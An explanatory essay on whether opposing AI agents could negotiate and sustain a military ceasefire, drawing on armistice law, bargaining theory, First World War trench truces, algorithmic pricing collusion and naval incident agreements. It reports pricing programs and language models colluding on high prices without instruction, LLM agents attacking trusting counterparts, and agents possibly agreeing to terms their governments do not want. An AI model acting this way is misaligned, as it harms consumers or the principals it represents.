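# Can opposing AI systems negotiate a ceasefire with each other, and what would make the bargain trustworthy?

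## What a ceasefire requires of two opposing machines

A ceasefire is an agreement between warring sides to stop fighting, for a fixed time or until further notice, without settling the dispute between them. So far the negotiators have been human, such as officers under a white flag, diplomats, and mediators who carry messages between governments that will not meet. Armed forces are now putting more artificial intelligence into their weapons and command systems, which raises the question of whether AI systems acting for the two sides could reach a ceasefire with each other without a human go-between, and what would justify either side in relying on it.

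An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person, government or command, called its principal, with little or no step-by-step direction. Two opposing agents would have to open a channel, exchange enough information to find terms, agree to stop, and then keep the ceasefire in place among forces that still distrust each other. Nobody appears to have documented a ceasefire that AI systems reached in this way. The existing precedents are partial and include historical truces, experiments in which AI agents bargain or threaten, and proofs about programs that can read each other's code.

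### Who may conclude a ceasefire

The basic treaty rules on ceasefires are in the Regulations annexed to *Hague Convention IV* (1907) on land warfare, which use the older word "armistice". Under Article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement between the warring parties. If they set no end date, either may resume fighting at any time, provided it gives the enemy whatever warning they agreed on. Under Article 37, an armistice may be general, stopping operations everywhere, or local, stopping them only between certain units within a fixed radius.

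Levie (1956), in *The Nature and Scope of the Armistice Agreement*, treats a ceasefire as the core of every armistice, since without one there would be no armistice. A ceasefire leaves two armed enemies where they were, and Levie insists that they are still legally at war. After the armistice of 1918, the United States Supreme Court held that complete peace had not yet come about.

A general armistice stops all hostilities and often carries political and economic terms, so in Levie's account negotiators can make one only on behalf of the sovereign state. The state can consent by ratifying the text after its negotiators have agreed it, or by giving them "full powers" beforehand, which is formal authority to commit the state. Levie found that in modern practice states prefer full powers, and that no state ratified the armistice agreements of either world war. He also thought the choice between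 soldiers and diplomats as negotiators had lost most of its importance by 1956, because modern communications let governments at home make the decision.

An AI agent fits into this scheme only through delegation. A government could let its agent draft terms and then ratify them, so that humans still make the decision. Or it could authorise the agent in advance within limits, such as a pause of up to 48 hours in one named sector. Advance authorisation is faster, but the enemy has to know the limits. Article 32 protects "a person" whom a belligerent has authorised to communicate with the other side, and the drafters of 1907 had only human envoys in mind. On a cautious reading, a machine has no standing of its own and only transmits the consent of whoever authorised it.

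Formal authority also has little effect if the troops do not obey it. Levie describes an armistice from April 1814, after Napoleon's abdication, when it was unclear how far the new king's representative controlled Napoleon's army. The armistice suspended hostilities only if the French commanders first indicated to the allied troops facing them that they recognised his authority. An enemy negotiating with an AI agent would have reason to ask for similar confirmation from the officers whose units the agent claims it can stop.

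Under Article 38, the parties must also notify the competent authorities and the troops of the agreement officially and in good time. The protocol that the United States and Spain signed in Washington on 12 August 1898 suspended hostilities upon signature but also called for notice to commanders as soon as possible. Spain later argued that the suspension took effect at signature, while the United States argued that it took effect only when the notice arrived. The validity of Manila's capitulation depended on the answer. Two machines might agree in seconds, but the order would still reach scattered units at different times, and some might be jammed or out of contact.

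### How far machines do the fighting now

At present a ceasefire order would mostly have to pass through human operators. KPBS's *Killer robots*, a November 2026 dispatch from Geneva by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza are semi-autonomous, with humans remotely in control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in some cases, though not widely. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), a campaign group's statement, goes further and treats autonomous killing as a present reality, but it offers no cases or figures. These accounts suggest that fully independent strikes probably happen, but that most drones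 do not yet fight this way.

All three pieces reported on the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty ratified by 128 countries. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to KPBS, governments have two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and the UN Secretary-General wanted a binding deal within the year. The United States instead proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, and Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a text.

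The delegates were debating machines that kill, but one point from the debate also applies to machines that negotiate. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that the commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for a violation. If an agent agreed to a ceasefire and its side then broke it, the enemy would presumably look for a human to hold responsible.

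### Why a deal can exist and still fail

Every further day of war harms both sides, which gives them a reason to agree to stop. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) made their failure to do so the central puzzle. If two sides could foresee where the fighting would leave them, both would do better to accept that result at once and avoid the losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents them from finding a settlement that both prefer, not just that one side expects to gain from fighting.

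In a simple example, two sides, A and B, are fighting over a territory worth 100. If they fight to the end, A will win all of it with probability 0.6, and each side will suffer losses worth 10 from the fighting.

- A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war.
- B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from war.

Any split that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30 is better for both sides than fighting, so A's share can lie anywhere between 50 and 70. This is the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*(A) and *c*(B) are the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *c*(A) to *p* + *c*(B). Its width is the sum of the costs, here 20. If A is stronger, the range shifts upwards but does not close.

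Fearon needs three assumptions for this. The sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not enjoy gambling with the stakes. And they must be able to divide the prize finely. He was writing about how wars begin, but the same arithmetic applies during a war if 0.6 stands for A's chances from today onwards and 10 for the costs still to come, since neither side can recover past costs.

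#### Private information

Suppose B underestimates A and puts A's chance of winning at 0.35. B then expects 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 from fighting on, so it will offer A at most 45. A estimates its own strength correctly and will not take less than 50. The war continues, although a range of deals would leave both sides better off.

Fearon calls what one side knows about its own strength or resolve, and the other does not, private information. Private information alone does not explain the failure, because A could tell B how strong it is, and two rational sides with the same facts should arrive at the same estimate. But B has no reason to believe A, since a weak A hoping for better terms would also claim to be strong. Statements that a side can make without giving anything up or binding anyone are called cheap talk. Fearon works through a model in which one side makes an announcement before the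 other decides how much to take. If the announcement affects nobody's payoffs, the taker demands the same amount whatever was announced, except in equilibria where the taker picks its demand at random.

Proof of military strength would be more convincing than a claim, but it can be dangerous to give. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how far its own army had improved. It was also willing to compromise. But it could not convince the Russians by describing its forces, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

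Even a B that keeps an open mind may choose to risk war. Suppose it thinks A is equally likely to be strong (0.6) or weak (0.35). Either kind of opponent would accept an offer of 50, which leaves B with 50 for certain. Only the weak one would accept 25. If B offers 25, it has an even chance of keeping 75 or facing a war worth 30 to it, for an average of 52.5. The lower offer is better for B on average, so there is an even chance that fighting continues even though both sides are rational and well informed about the odds.

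A side can make its claims more believable by taking steps that a weaker side would hesitate to take, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. Fearon warns that such steps work partly by creating a real danger of war. Whether cryptography or sealed hardware could let machines prove their strength with less risk is a separate question.

#### Commitment problems

A ceasefire can fail even without uncertainty. Suppose A and B agree on every number, but A will use the pause to rearm, raising its chance of winning to 0.9. A can then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from war and will accept nothing less, so B can get at most 20. B can expect 30 by fighting today, so it fights on.

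A would promise not to exploit its new strength, since a settlement now would spare it the losses of fighting. But once it has rearmed it will have every reason to reopen the terms, and B can foresee this. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want today fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. It can arise without bad faith or hatred. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. The armistice rules give B little protection either. By Levie's reading of modern practice, a belligerent may do anything during an armistice that the terms do not specifically forbid, so A breaks no rule by rearming unless the terms forbid it.

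How large does the shift have to be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Write *M*(A) and *M*(B) for what each side can secure by fighting now, *M′*(A) for what A will be able to secure after the pause, *V* for the total value at stake, and δ for the weight the sides put on the future (close to 1 if the pause is short). During the pause A can hand B everything. After it, A cannot credibly leave B more than *V* − *M′*(A), because A could always get *M′*(A) by going back to war. If even this best offer falls short of *M*(B), B fights. Rearranged, that happens when

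δ*M′*(A) − *M*(A) > *V* − [*M*(A) + *M*(B)].

The left side is the growth in A's power, and the right side is the surplus that peace would save. In the example with a short pause, the left side is 80 − 50 = 30 and the right side is 100 − 80 = 20, so bargaining breaks down. If rearmament had raised A's chance only to 0.75, B could still have hoped for as much as 35, and a ceasefire would have been possible. The tipping point is a chance of 0.8. The two obvious ways to save such a deal are to limit what A may do during the pause or to slow it down.

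Surprise attack creates a similar difficulty. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A has a 0.75 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.45 chance if B does. A then needs at least 65 to leave B alone, but B will concede no more than 55, so no split can hold by itself. The threat of retaliation has sustained other truces, but a side destroyed by the first strike cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone start many wars. He finds no leaders in July 1914 who thought one side would want to attack however the diplomatic issues were settled. More plausibly, first-strike advantages narrow the range of acceptable bargains and make other problems harder to solve.

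#### Stakes that cannot be split, and which problem runs deeper

Fearon's third obstacle, which he finds less convincing, is that some stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, may be impossible to divide. If the territory in the example must go entirely to one side, no split between 50 and 70 is available.

Powell shows that a deal exists anyway. The two sides could draw lots, with a 0.6 chance that A gets everything and a 0.4 chance that B does. A would expect 60 instead of 50, and B 40 instead of 30. The obstacle is that the loser still has an army after the draw, and no court can make it hand over the land. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if it is binding. On this argument, indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem, so Fearon's three obstacles reduce to two.

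Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war, though he does not deny that it matters. His main evidence is that some wars last a long time. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, so ignorance is unlikely to be what keeps them fighting. He also cites the British government, which learned more about Hitler after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. What it learned persuaded it that it could not satisfy him, and this brought war closer. This is a serious difficulty for anyone hoping that two AI agents could end a war by pooling their data, since complete openness would solve only one of the two problems.

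The commitment account also has a gap: it explains why wars start but only partly explains when they can stop. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the account does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If B cannot believe A's promise today, the account does not explain what happens on the battlefield to make the same promise believable next month. Leventoğlu and Slantchev model war as a sequence of battles with chances to settle throughout.

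### Six needs

A ceasefire between machines would need six things: a working channel, honest information, kept promises, a counterpart that each side can verify, a way to detect violations, and agents loyal to their own principals. Honest information and kept promises address Fearon's two problems. The other four are needed because the parties are enemies who cannot see each other and are negotiating through software.

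Opposing forces no longer have to send someone with a white flag to open a channel. The U.S. Army's Field Manual FM 27-10, in a Chinese–English text posted in 2017, notes the growing importance of radio messages and messages dropped from aircraft as a prelude to talks. There is some evidence that a channel alone can change how AI agents behave. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of language models choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing. Each model did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Across 80 games with four models, 65% ended in conflict. When the models could send each other non-binding public messages, the figure fell to 42.5%. The remaining conflicts were disproportionately one-sided, with one agent attacking while the other held back, which is the outcome a party to a ceasefire has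 most reason to fear. When the models knew in advance that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. Chupilkin does not claim that these results apply to states, and a game with two moves is far simpler than a war. The results do suggest that talking sometimes helps but leaves a trusting side exposed to attack.

Armies have long had to verify whom they are negotiating with. A white flag in battle might mean that an army wishes to negotiate, or only that a few soldiers are giving up, and the U.S. Army tells its officers to establish with reasonable certainty that the enemy commander authorised it. With software, the agent at the other end might also be an impostor, or a system whose operators have altered it since the last exchange. Either side could also use the channel to spy. Article 33 of the Hague Regulations lets a commander refuse an envoy, or take steps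 to stop him using his mission to gather information, and a machine that answers thousands of questions an hour would call for at least as much care.

Detection matters because the legal remedies depend on who fired. Under Article 40, a serious violation by one party entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately. Under Article 41, a violation by private persons acting on their own initiative entitles the injured party only to demand their punishment or compensation. A drone might attack after the deadline because it was ordered to, because its software failed, or because the notice never reached it. The 1907 rules have no category for a weapon that acts on its own, and an agent with seconds to classify the attack could restart the war if it classifies it wrongly.

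The last need, loyalty, is missing from the simple model because Fearon treats each side as a single actor with one set of interests. He sets aside the possibility that leaders gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer. A government that delegates negotiation to an AI agent faces a similar problem. The agent might value reaching an agreement more than the government does, or misunderstand what the government would accept, and two such agents could settle on terms that neither government wants. Fearon observes that leaders can make their statements more credible when going back on them would hurt them politically at home. A software agent faces no voters, so any penalty for breaking its word would have to fall on the people who deployed it, or come from the way they built it.

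## Truces held by retaliation: trench warfare and pricing algorithms

On the Western Front of the First World War, opposing units often kept informal ceasefires. Along quiet stretches of the line, they aimed to miss and left each other's supply wagons alone. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed this "live and let live" system from diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, used Ashworth's evidence to argue that enemies can keep a truce through the threat of retaliation alone. Competing pricing programs may have learned something similar without exchanging messages. The threat of retaliation would be the simplest basis for a ceasefire between AI agents, since each side would only have to see what the other did and be able to hit back, without having to believe anything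 the other said.

### How the trench truces worked

Soldiers at the front spent 90% of their time in combat on small-scale fighting, according to the publisher's synopsis of Ashworth's *Trench Warfare 1914-18* (Pan Macmillan). In small fights, they had choices that a major attack did not allow.

In Axelrod's account, the restraint often began with meals. Both armies brought up rations after dark, and for a few nights the guns stayed quiet. By November 1914, one British unit's ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back. Bad weather also stopped the shooting, which sometimes did not resume when the weather improved. Some units arranged truces by shouting or signalling, but their commanders court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken agreements became rare. Tacit truces were harder to suppress. In the summer of 1915, either side could easily have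 shelled the road that carried the other's food and water, but each knew that the other would retaliate by cutting off its supplies.

The troops took care to show that they were holding back by choice. German snipers, for example, fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole through it. When one side went too far, the other often answered with two or three shots for one. Axelrod thinks these exchanges usually died down because the side that had started them did not escalate again, and because many shots missed. Battalions changed places about every eight days, so the departing troops explained the local understandings to their replacements. The truces were vulnerable to the artillery, which stood further back and had less to fear from reprisals.

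One salvo landed while British and Saxon soldiers were standing in the open on their parapets. It hurt nobody, and a German climbed back up and shouted, "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt," blaming the Prussian artillery. His apology was more credible because he came within rifle range to make it.

The high commands on both sides wanted constant aggression, but they could not tell from a distance who was shooting to kill. Some guns fired at the same target at the same time every evening, which satisfied headquarters and let the enemy keep clear. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof of a patrol. This ended when headquarters ordered raids on the enemy's trenches by parties of 10 to 200 men, because prisoners or casualties proved that the men had gone. The raided side could not tell whether more attacks would follow, and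 its own headquarters ordered raids in return, so the retaliation no longer died down. According to Axelrod, the British command wanted to show its French allies that it was doing its part, and had not set out to destroy the truces.

Some political scientists reject Axelrod's explanation. According to the politics site Good Authority, he misapplied game theory to the trenches, a point Joanne Gowa also made in a 1986 review. The dispute is over whether soldiers were tempted to shoot. Axelrod assumes they were, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous in the next big battle. If a private soldier gained almost nothing by killing someone who was leaving him alone, he needed no threat of retaliation to hold his fire, and the truces are weaker evidence that threats work.

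The truces also served the soldiers rather than the states they fought for. The Allied command was fighting a war of attrition, in which equal losses favoured the side with more men. An AI agent that negotiates for a high command would inherit the command's aims, so it would have had no reason to seek these truces.

### The arithmetic of retaliation

Axelrod treats each quiet sector as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each side either holds its fire or attacks, and the usual illustrative payoffs are:

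- 5 for attacking while the other side holds its fire;
- 3 each if both hold their fire;
- 1 each if both attack;
- 0 for holding fire while the other side attacks.

In a single round, attacking is better whatever the other side does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. (Programs that can read each other's code may be able to avoid this even in a single round.)

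Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose each side holds its fire until it sees a violation and then attacks forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Let *d* be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with this one, like δ in Powell's condition. Keeping the truce is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good if

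3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. A side that cares less than half as much about the next round as about this one will attack, even if it is certain to be caught.

Retaliation can sustain a truce only if the two sides don't know which round is the last. If they do, nobody can punish an attack in that round, so both attack. Since both will attack in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This fits Chupilkin's result that language models attacked in every game when they knew it would last exactly ten rounds. A 48-hour pause between two machines would have the same weakness unless both expected to extend it.

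#### When some violations go unseen

Now suppose the victim detects each violation with probability *q*. If it does, the truce ends and each later round is worth 1. If it does not, the truce continues and each later round is worth 3. One violation is then worth

5 + *d*[*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3]/(1 − *d*).

Compared with keeping the truce, the attacker gains 2 immediately. With probability *q* it loses 2 in every later round, an expected loss of 2*dq*/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

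2*dq*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, or *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d*.

With *d* = 0.9, the truce holds if each side detects about 11% of violations. With *d* = 0.6, each side must detect about 67%, and with *d* = 0.5, all of them. Patient enemies can therefore keep a truce even with poor surveillance. A government that expects to lose power or be overrun next month gives little weight to the future, so even good sensors may not be enough to deter it from breaking the truce.

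### False alarms and the price of forgiveness

Sensors also report attacks that did not happen. If there is a 1% chance in each round that one side wrongly registers a violation, and retaliation is permanent, the truce lasts 1/0.01 = 100 rounds on average. That is a little over three months if the two machines check on each other once a day, but less than two minutes if they check every second. For the truce to last 30 days on average with a check every second, there could be no more than about one false alarm in 2.6 million checks.

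Speed also helps, because the next second matters almost as much as this one. That puts *d* very close to 1, so even a tiny detection rate is enough, provided that an attack gains little before the other side can respond. But each extra check is another chance of error. More sensitive sensors do not solve this problem either, because they catch more real attacks but also raise more false alarms.

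The usual remedy is to forgive. The simplest forgiving strategy is tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. It can still get stuck, because after one mistaken reprisal the two sides may take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. A sturdier rule is to punish for a fixed number of rounds, *k*, and then resume the truce. A violator now loses 2 per round for *k* rounds instead of forever, so restraint requires roughly

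*q* ≥ 1/(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵏ).

At *d* = 0.9, five rounds of punishment require a detection rate of about 27% to deter violations, compared with 11% under permanent retaliation. Two rounds require 58%, and a single round is too mild to deter even a violator who is always caught. But limited punishment lets the truce resume after a mistake. With a 1% error rate and five-round punishments, about 100 of every 105 rounds are peaceful. Both sides must be able to recognise a reprisal and know when it is due to end, or the side being punished will retaliate as if it were a new violation.

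### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Economists have tested this logic on machines by letting pricing programs compete. Two shops selling similar goods are in much the same position as two battalions. Both profit if both keep prices high, but each would gain in the short run by undercutting the other. The competitive price is what they would charge if they competed only once, and the monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge.

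In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pricing programs compete using Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Each program chose among 15 prices, saw both prices from the previous round, and at first experimented at random. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Across the range of settings, average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In one set of 1,000 runs, the researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The program forced to undercut lost money in more than 95% of cases, typically 3% to 4% of its discounted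 profits.

Other results fit the theory. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the programs' *d* from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and programs without memory gained little. No program learned to retaliate permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that the programs were still experimenting, so under permanent retaliation an accidental price cut would eventually have trapped both in a price war.

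#### Is it really retaliation?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, accept the high prices but question the explanation. They rebuilt the same simulation and found the same pattern of price cuts and recovery in pairs that had trained together. They then switched off learning, tested the frozen strategies, and concluded that the apparent punishment deters only price cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose. In their view, high prices last because the programs never try the profitable cuts.

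Economists call this "spurious" collusion, while genuine collusion is sustained by a threat of punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains mathematically how Q-learning programs can get locked into high prices without any punishment scheme once they stop experimenting. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites a finding by Epivent and Lambin that such programs cut prices after a rival raises its price as well as after it cuts it. A price rise doesn't harm the competing firm, so this response looks more like a learned reflex than deterrence.

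A truce that lasts only because neither side has discovered a profitable attack will end when one of them does, and armies have staff assigned to look for one. The simulations are good evidence that machines can settle into restraint without talking, but it is disputed whether they show machines learning to enforce it.

They also learn slowly. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that in a real market where prices change every hour, a million rounds would take more than a century. The learned habits also don't always transfer. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes work in which collusion broke down once the programs moved from their training environment to the market. Military agents would have to train in simulation, so they could have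 the same problem when first deployed.

#### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, and the researchers tried to correct for this using adoption decisions at brand headquarters. In the working-paper version, they found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by one of the researchers, gives a later figure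 of 30% for markets with two or three stations where all adopted.

The difference between one adopter and two suggests that the programs were responding to each other. But the researchers could not see inside the software, so they could not tell whether retaliation kept the margins high.

#### Language models as price-setters

Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in nearly the same market and told each to maximise long-run profit. The models saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and could write notes to themselves, but could not message each other. The researchers ran 21 games of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that the model should avoid anything that undermines profitability,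 and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but they were higher under the first, where profits came close to the monopoly level.

Some of the models' notes mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. To test whether such notes affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound the games and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. This is better evidence of a mechanism than price patterns alone, although the swap also erased the model's other notes.

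A mixed pairing is more worrying for anyone planning a ceasefire, because one side profited from the other's restraint. When a model with the first instructions faced one with the second, both still priced above the competitive level, but the second undercut the first and earned more.

The result has held up in part. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first condition with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47 but below the monopoly price of 1.92. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated both conditions with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the first instructions 76% of games ended above the competitive price, but under the second only 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive one. A few words in the instructions can therefore decide whether there is any restraint,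 and in a war each side would write its own agent's instructions in secret.

Garra also tried to break the collusion. A warning in the instructions reduced prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding an unpredictable third seller pushed them lower still. The goal in a ceasefire would be to preserve cooperation, but the same pressures would apply, and an armed group outside the agreement could undermine it much as the third seller undermined the collusion.

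### Why prices are easier than war

Prices are public and exact, so a seller cannot disguise a price cut or blame it on another seller. Calvano and colleagues assume that each pricing program sees every rival's price, and note that Amazon lets sellers look up current and past prices with a simple query. Armies, by contrast, hide their movements, and an artillery shell carries no reliable record of who ordered it to be fired.

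Pricing errors are also survivable, because a shop that a rival undercuts loses only some profit and can respond in the next round. The 11% detection rate assumed that a surprise attack was worth only 5. If it were worth 20, with the other payoffs unchanged, the gain from cheating would be 17 instead of 2, and a truce with *d* = 0.9 would need a detection rate of about 94%. If the attack were worth more than 21, even perfect detection would not be enough. Retaliation is therefore better suited to stopping sniping and small raids than a decisive offensive.

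Finally, collusion tends to weaken as the number of participants grows. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies markets with different language models, notes that theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest the same. Many wars involve allies, militias and foreign backers, any of whom can break a truce.

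### Counting violations and attributing them

The war in eastern Ukraine shows how far real monitoring can fall short of the *q* in the formula. From 2014 to 2022, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) kept unarmed civilian monitors there. They used patrols, cameras and drones, and in 2017 alone they recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations. Their reports listed explosions, bursts of fire and single shots, often with an estimated direction and distance, but usually did not say which side was responsible. Inspecting a crater could show where a shell had come from, but not who had fired it or whether it was return fire. Armed men also blocked patrols, and jamming disrupted the drones.

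In the model, a violation counts as detected only if the victim knows who committed it. If monitors heard every explosion but could attribute only one in ten, *q* would be 0.1, slightly too low for the threat of retaliation to deter even two patient enemies.

Better-designed agreements can ease the problem. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states. Peace lasted longer under agreements with stronger provisions, even after she allowed for circumstances that made peace more or less likely from the start. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions for settling disputes all appeared to help. Enemies who already wanted peace may have been readier to accept strong terms. Fortna's controls cannot fully rule this out, but they make it less likely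 to explain the whole effect.

Each of these provisions changes a quantity in the model. A demilitarised zone makes violations easier to detect, because any soldier inside it is a violation, and the distance between the two sides reduces what a surprise attack can gain. An outside guarantee adds to the punishment for breaking the truce. A joint commission lets the parties examine an incident before they respond, which is the best protection against false alarms. Two AI agents could do part of a commission's work by comparing sensor records within seconds of a reported attack. This would help only if each held its fire until the comparison was finished, and a real attacker could use that time to advance.

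## Opening a channel: naval signals and agent protocols

Before two opposing agents can compare sensor records or agree on anything else, they need a way to reach each other and a set of messages that both understand the same way. Rival navies solved part of this problem during the Cold War, when their ships and aircraft kept meeting at close range and crews had to explain their next moves.

### Signals between rival navies

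After several collisions and dangerous fly-pasts, the United States proposed talks to the Soviet Union in 1968. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American forces, lists the acts the agreement bans, including aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, shining searchlights into their bridges and deliberately interfering with their communications. As a rule, each side must also announce dangerous activities three to five days ahead, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

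In 1974 the two sides adopted a shared code. The 2008 version had about 50 signals, none of which means "hold fire". Crews can send them by flag, lamp or radio. "UY3 – 2" means that a ship is preparing for gunnery exercises and asks the other to keep clear of the hazard to its east. "RU2 – 5" means that it will start turning to port in about five minutes. The prefix YV1 marks what follows as part of this code, so that nobody looks it up in the international one. The receiver replies ZL1 if it has understood the signal and ZL3 if not.

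The historian Richard Moss explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that a Soviet concession made the agreement possible. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the U.S. Navy would accept only general rules of conduct. The Soviets gave way on the promise that they could raise the issue again, and Russian officials were still raising it in 2016 and 2017. The agreement also required little of either side, since it did not limit weapons or fleet size. The two navies discuss violations directly and at regular reviews, and under the American instruction, officers are not to treat these exchanges as diplomatic protests.

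Assessments of the agreement differ somewhat. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that it made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe, although Soviet warships still shouldered American ones in the 1980s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Other governments evidently found the model useful, as the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

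In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies adopted a similar set of rules, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It includes standard phrases, such as "alpha" for divers in the water (Star-Advertiser, *Asia-Pacific navies sign agreement to improve communication*). The navies had discussed the code since 2000, and China alone had rejected it in 2012 (Le Mière, 2014, *Managing unplanned encounters at sea*). Gary Li, an analyst quoted in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, said that China wanted to keep such a mechanism separate from its territorial disputes. He thought the code was easier to accept because it wasn't legally binding, which left governments more flexibility.

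A ceasefire also leaves the underlying dispute unsettled, so the same approach might help enemies agree on a set of signals, but it would not give them a reason to obey those signals. Two captains who want to avoid a collision both gain from signaling their next turn truthfully, whereas a side in a war may gain by announcing a pause and then attacking.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and caused it to crash. The fighter had dumped fuel and flown in front of the drone. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, these actions would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

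Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already proposed new rules for such encounters in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their International Autonomous Incidents Agreement would govern how autonomous aircraft, ships and vehicles behave near another country's forces. They cite prize law, the old rules on capturing ships in wartime, as a precedent because warships and privateers also operated largely on their own. Prize law covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves and how he had to treat their crews.

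A foreign observer cannot read a drone's code but can see what the drone does, so Horowitz and Scharre want rules about visible behaviour. They also prefer rules that a side would hurt itself by breaking. An army that kills soldiers who try to surrender, for example, gives the remaining enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the end. They suggest a "shoot-second" posture, in which countries announce that their autonomous craft will only return fire. If every country made this promise and kept it, no craft would fire first. An agreement could also include notices of deployments in disputed areas, markings that show how autonomous a craft is, and a hotline for incidents.

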